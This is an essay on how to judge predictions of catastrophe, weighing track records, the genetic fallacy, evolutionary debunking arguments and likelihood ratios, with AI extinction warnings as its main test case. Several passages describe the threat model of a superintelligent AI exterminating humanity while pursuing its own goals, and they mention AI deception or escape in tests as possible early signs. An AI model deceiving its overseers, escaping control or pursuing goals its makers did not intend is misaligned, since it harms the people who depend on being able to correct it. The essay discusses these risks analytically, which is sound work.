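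Choosing examples from technologies that people still use makes the problem worse. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises LeCun and the investor Marc Andreessen for comparing AI only with technologies that turned out to be safe. Drivers no longer see leaded petrol on sale, so it does not come to mind when we think of familiar inventions that once worried people.

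These objections defeat the argument from coffee, but a fair count of past warnings would still give a sensible starting estimate of how likely a new one is to be right. People need that estimate because nobody has time to study every warning. After Jensen and his deputy had wrongly predicted twenty dates, a Montana resident could reasonably ignore the twenty-first without checking it against the Book of Daniel.

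The more we have to rely on a person's word, the more that person's record should matter. If Jensen had shouted that the house next door was on fire, his neighbours could have looked out of the window, and his twenty failures would hardly have mattered. Most warnings are harder to check than that but don't rest entirely on trust. A layperson can't check a model of soot in the upper atmosphere, so the record of the scientists who built it is useful to her. Another specialist who can check the model should give their record less weight.

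Sceptics have track records too. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* checks the predictions of Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic, in the same way that the same writer checked futurists' predictions in 2022. That earlier review found most of the futurists' predictions wrong, in their reasoning as well as their results. Checking both sides is fairer than listing only one side's mistakes.

The podcasters Malcolm and Simone Collins reply to Alexander by comparing the features of past doom predictions that proved accurate with the features of those that did not. This is better than relying on a single example, but anyone who sorts predictions after learning the outcomes can find some feature that separates them. To test whether the feature helps, they would have to apply it to new warnings and wait for the outcomes. One feature they stress is whether people can do something about the danger.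 By the smoke detector principle, being able to act on a danger is a good reason to respond to that warning before another, but it does not make the danger more likely to be real.

### Fear of AI as a test case

The most disputed warning today is that AI could kill everyone. Landau-Taylor traces its most influential form to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default exterminate humanity while pursuing its own goals. In this view, the machine's makers have to match its goals to human ones on the first attempt. Yudkowsky avoids giving dates. *AI 2027* gives dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but not for the end of the world. When it was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for that arrival, but the years by which they gave it a 50 percent chance ranged from 2028 to 2032.

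Landau-Taylor compares such fears with those of Christians who expected the Last Judgement. He finds the effects on believers "remarkably similar", though he thinks the beliefs differ, because the Christians expected Christ to bring a permanent utopia and modern doomsayers expect technology to bring destruction. The resemblance is closer than he allows in the case of AI, because Yudkowsky thinks that a machine with the right goals would create a permanent utopia. Other critics go further and call the fear of AI a modern messianic prophecy. But a true story can resemble a false one, so the resemblance is a reason to examine the argument carefully but does not identify an error in it.

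Landau-Taylor's more serious objection is that those who warn of doom move without justification from "this could happen" to "this will happen soon". He points to a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would transform the world. To simplify the analysis, the report assumed a way of developing AI that it called "relatively unrealistic". He also dismisses surveys of when researchers expect superhuman AI, citing work by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock on when it is useful to combine forecasts. But if such forecasts are worthless, they also can't support the view that the danger is far away. Landau-Taylor himself makes a forecast when he says that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation. He wrote that in April, and AI is developing so fast that such a judgement can go out of date within months.

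To make their case without relying on anyone's reputation, those who warn of AI doom would need evidence that AI systems are gaining the necessary abilities, that the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that people could not correct or stop them in time. They should also say what signs they expect to see before the disaster, such as particular kinds of deception or escape in tests, and by when, and lower their estimates of the risk if those signs do not appear. Landau-Taylor complains with some justice that careful authors describe only possible scenarios, so nobody can ever prove them wrong. Predicting early signs would answer that complaint, because we could check the predictions before any disaster.

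Critics who rely on the record of failed predictions would need a fair list of past warnings and a reason to put AI with the failures. Without these, they have to find the faulty step in the argument about AI risk, as Landau-Taylor himself recommends, for instance by showing that more capable systems become easier to control. They should also say in advance which test results would change their minds, because otherwise their view is as hard to refute as a prophecy with no date.

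Landau-Taylor asks for an argument with no critical step missing before anyone believes the latest prediction of doom. That is a reasonable standard for belief, but the smoke detector principle could justify a government paying for cheap, effective safety tests on much weaker evidence.

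## If fear of the end has evolved causes, is it unjustified?

Some critics of doom predictions look for mistakes in the predictions, others explain why people believe them, and many do both. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could soon cause human extinction. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) calls the claim "absolutely preposterous" and tries both to rebut Coxon and to explain why people get "sucked into" such stories. A good rebuttal would show that Coxon is wrong, but it is less clear what an explanation would show, even if psychologists proved that evolution had made people like him fearful.

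### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, where "genetic" refers to origins, not genes. The LibreTexts textbook page *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of Sigmund Freud telling a patient that her reasons for believing in God must be faulty because she needed a strong father figure. She may have needed one, but her reasons could still be good. The writer C. S. Lewis used the name "Bulverism" for the similar habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to make the mistake.

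The age of a fear, like its evolved causes, doesn't show that the fear is unjustified. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls "the end of the world is nigh" one of humanity's oldest catch cries, but people have also been shouting "fire" for a very long time, sometimes because there was one.

But a belief's origin is sometimes relevant to whether it is true, as Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* If a belief comes from a reliable process, such as seeing a cat on a mat in daylight, its origin is a good reason to think it true. An unreliable process is not a good reason to think a belief false, because even a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right half the time. The origin counts against the belief only if the process is usually wrong. Klement's example is trusting an astrologer's very detailed prediction about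 someone's life. Similarly, a preacher who picks one day out of thousands for the end of the world will almost certainly be wrong, whatever his motives, because the prediction is so specific.

Klement also describes an argument that an account of a belief's origins can defeat, namely that a belief must have some truth in it because so many people hold it. This works only if the belief's truth is the best explanation of why so many people hold it. Someone might argue this way from Wagar's claim that every culture has had visions of the end, and it would be fair to reply that missionaries, conquest and frightening stories explain the visions just as well. The reply removes one reason for expecting the end but doesn't affect any others.

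### Kahane's debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out a more careful argument from origins. He begins with a suggestion that Karl Marx developed his views on alienation because he had a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if that is true, we would have to find flaws in Marx's reasons to reject his views. But if someone decided what to believe by flipping a coin, she would have no justification for the belief once she realised what she had done. Kahane calls a process like this "off track", because it does not respond to the truth. His argument has two premises:

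- some process explains why a person holds a belief;
- that process is off track.

It follows that the person's belief is unjustified, though it may still be true.

The first premise is harder to establish than it looks. Kahane points out that Albert Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that this does not count against the theory of relativity. To undermine a belief, an off-track process must explain it without the person's good reasons playing a part. Suppose a film about nuclear war terrifies a girl, and she grows up to study missile accidents. The film explains why she chose the subject, but her belief now rests on what she has learned about accidents.

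Kahane focuses mainly on moral beliefs. He thinks debunking matters most there, where people eventually run out of reasons and have to rely on intuition. People who fear a particular hazard can usually look for more evidence, by tracking an asteroid or counting warheads. Nobody can inspect the Last Judgement this way, so someone who expects it has less to fall back on if her reasons fail.

In *Irrelevant Influences*, the philosopher Katia Vavova (2016) argues that when a person learns that something irrelevant influenced her belief, how much confidence she should lose depends on how good a reason she has to think she is mistaken. That reason must be independent of the belief itself. Vavova imagines volunteers who read some data and conclude that pets help sick old people. The experimenters then reveal that they used hidden images to push half the volunteers towards that conclusion. A volunteer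 must now become less confident, and she can't reply that pets do help, so she must have been in the lucky half. An experimenter might, for all she knows, have seen such images too, but she has no particular reason to think so and need not worry.

Someone who hears only that evolution may have made people fearful is in much the same position as the experimenter. A follower of Harold Camping was more like the volunteer, because he knew that followers of many other prophets had felt just as sure and that nearly all of them must have been wrong. He could not reassure himself by saying he was lucky to have found the right prophet.

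Many cases fall in between. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) argues that an irrelevant influence can give a person reason to do something about her worry without giving her reason to drop the belief. For example, a climate activist who suspects that she enjoys bad news could read her most careful critics.

### Which accounts debunk the fear?

The rewards that the need account describes, such as meaning and company, do not depend on whether the end is coming, so on that account the process that produces the belief is off track. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, reach a similar conclusion about religion. They look for a "Milvian bridge", a link that would make true beliefs more useful for survival than false ones, named after the battle that Constantine supposedly won because his Christian beliefs were true.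 They find no such link for religious beliefs, since none of the leading theories of how religion evolved refers to the truth of the beliefs, and no serious theologian compares religions by how many children their members have.

If true, the need account would therefore undermine the belief the most. But the evidence that a need explains the belief is weak, especially for people who expect total ruin and get no comfort from it.

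The bias account does less to undermine the fear's justification. Wilkins and Griffiths point out that a mental shortcut saves a great deal of effort and is right often enough to be worth using. A farmer who fears floods because he easily remembers several is using a sensible method, while someone who fears a plague of zombies because she easily remembers several films is using the same method on bad evidence. Learning about the bias should make both of them check where their examples came from, but only the second will find that hers aren't based on real events.

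On the vigilance account, the second premise of the debunking argument is mostly false, because an oversensitive alarm still responds to danger. Wilkins and Griffiths argue that an animal that accepts some errors to get the truths that matter most is still tracking the truth as well as its resources allow. They compare it to rabbits, which evolved to escape predators even though predators often catch them.

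If the evidence account is right, there is nothing to debunk, because the belief comes from signs of real danger.

### How much an oversensitive alarm should change our minds

We can roughly measure how strongly a fear counts as evidence of danger by its likelihood ratio. This is the chance that a person would feel the fear if the danger were real, divided by the chance that she would feel it if it were not. To update her estimate, she multiplies her prior odds of danger by this ratio.

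Suppose a danger has a 1 percent chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 99. A nervous person would feel afraid 90 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. Her fear is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the odds to 3 to 99, a chance of about 2.9 percent. The table compares this alarm with other signals, using invented figures and the same 1 percent starting chance.

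| Source of the warning | Warning if the danger is real | Warning if it is not | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A need that the belief satisfies | 30% | 30% | 1% | 1% |
| Examples that come easily to mind | 45% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| An oversensitive alarm | 90% | 30% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| A careful measurement | 90% | 1% | 48% | 0.1% |

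The nervous person should still think there is almost certainly no danger. But by Nesse's smoke detector principle, her fear can be enough to act on. If escaping is a fiftieth as bad as the harm it would prevent, she should act when the chance of danger is above 2 percent, and her fear is evidence that raises the chance from below 2 percent to above it. Her calm would be stronger evidence than her fear, because it would divide the odds of danger by seven.

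Adding more frightened people strengthens the evidence of danger only if their fears are independent. If three people with the same kind of alarm notice three separate signs, their combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and the chance of danger rises to about 21 percent. If all three are reacting to the same sermon, the chance may stay near 2.9 percent.

These figures apply better to a lion than to human extinction. A virus in a laboratory freezer doesn't trigger an evolved fear response, so a person would feel much the same whether or not it was about to escape. For such a danger the ratio is close to 1, and neither fear nor calm is much evidence about the risk.

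Fire brigades often deal with weak signals. According to *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems*, automatic systems produced 42.7 percent of Poland's false fire alarms in 2021 but only 1.3 percent of the real ones. This is probably partly because many fires start where nobody has installed a system. A dispatcher should trust an automatic alarm much less than a caller who can see flames, but still take it more seriously than no alarm from the same building.

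### Levy's test for sincere belief

In a 2024 essay for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that we should discount predictions of catastrophe to some degree because people find them attractive. People enjoy stories about the end of the world, so they may find factual claims about it more convincing than they should. They often watch factual programmes for entertainment, and can slip into treating the claims as they would fiction. Levy suspects that few viewers of *Ancient Aliens*, a television series about extraterrestrials visiting early civilisations, believed it, though some were so absorbed that they might have said they did.

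He suggests two signs that people are only playing at belief. They cite very weak evidence, such as not being able to see how the Egyptians built the pyramids, and they do little about it beyond posting on social media.

Climate scientists show neither sign. Levy thinks they have to meet an even higher standard of evidence than most scientists because well-funded sceptics scrutinise their work. The scientists are anxious about the future, and some have decided not to have children. Levy concludes that a fascination with doom does not explain why they expect catastrophic events.

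Levy also considers how many people are convinced by such predictions. He says believers who gave up jobs or money for a prophecy were always a tiny minority, and that there are only a few reports, mostly anecdotal, of William Miller's followers abandoning their businesses. Few experts accepted Paul Ehrlich's predictions of famine.

But sincere believers in false prophecies have also made great sacrifices. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) mentions medieval French peasants who left their fields to follow self-appointed prophets. Camping's followers turned down hundreds of dollars. Most Xhosa men took part in the cattle killing, so such sacrifices are not always confined to a tiny minority. The Xhosa had good evidence that their cattle were dying, but none that the dead would rise. Even the decision not to have children has a religious parallel in the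 celibate Shakers.

People's actions can show that they sincerely hold a belief, but not that they have good reasons for it. Failing to act on a belief is also an unreliable sign of insincerity, since the Adventists in the Camping experiment could sincerely expect the end within decades and still value next month's money normally. Levy's case for trusting climate scientists depends on their evidence, particularly on its having survived checks by hostile critics. Claiming to be scientific is not enough. Hughes notes that revolutionary socialism and fascism made promises like those of religious movements while claiming a basis in science, the nation or the state.

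Levy thought it was probably too soon to judge whether the experts who fear AI are sincere and responding to good evidence. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that they are sincere but finds their tone strange. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent, Wennerberg thought he sounded as if he were sharing a fun fact. Tone is poor evidence of whether someone is sincere, because people joke about things that frighten them and researchers learn to write drily. Coxon gave up his job, which is better evidence of sincerity but doesn't show whether he is right.

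### Complacency has causes too

Anyone who debunks fear of the end should also ask why other people feel safe. Kahane points out that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute, and that critics should first check that no similar influence shaped their own view. Feeling safe may have such causes too, since McKay and Dennett's best example of an evolved false belief was an inflated view of one's own prospects, and people also neglect disasters that have never happened.

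Enthusiasm for new technology can have the same roots as fear of it. Hughes argues that both utopian and apocalyptic ideas about technology resemble older religious hopes and fears, and that they can lead people to underestimate or overestimate risks. He thinks knowing about these tendencies helps us separate a sound assessment of a risk from the emotions that come with it.

If their evolved causes make both fear and calm unreliable guides to the risk of disaster, we should judge that risk from other evidence rather than assume that disaster is as likely as safety. Humanity's long survival shows that the yearly risk of a natural catastrophe that kills everyone is very low. We have no such record for an engineered virus, so that risk remains uncertain, and feeling safe is no more justified than feeling afraid.

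### Testimony and argument

How much a belief's cause matters also depends on what support the believer offers. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony, which we accept on someone's word, from argument, which we can check for ourselves. A liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar can still make a valid argument.

How much we should trust a feeling of dread or a rumour that the end is near depends on its source, as it does with testimony. If we learn that the feeling comes from an oversensitive alarm, or that the rumour spread because it was exciting, we should trust it less. But suppose an astronomer who has been terrified of asteroids since childhood calculates that one will hit the Earth. Other astronomers can measure the orbit and repeat the calculation. If they get the same result, her fear is no reason to doubt it.

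Expert estimates of risk often combine evidence with personal judgement. When a researcher says that a new technology has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, part of the figure may come from test results that others can examine, and part from the researcher's own judgement. An evolved fear could have influenced that judgement and raised the estimate, while optimism or loyalty to an employer could have lowered it. The test results remain valid evidence unless someone finds a fault in them.
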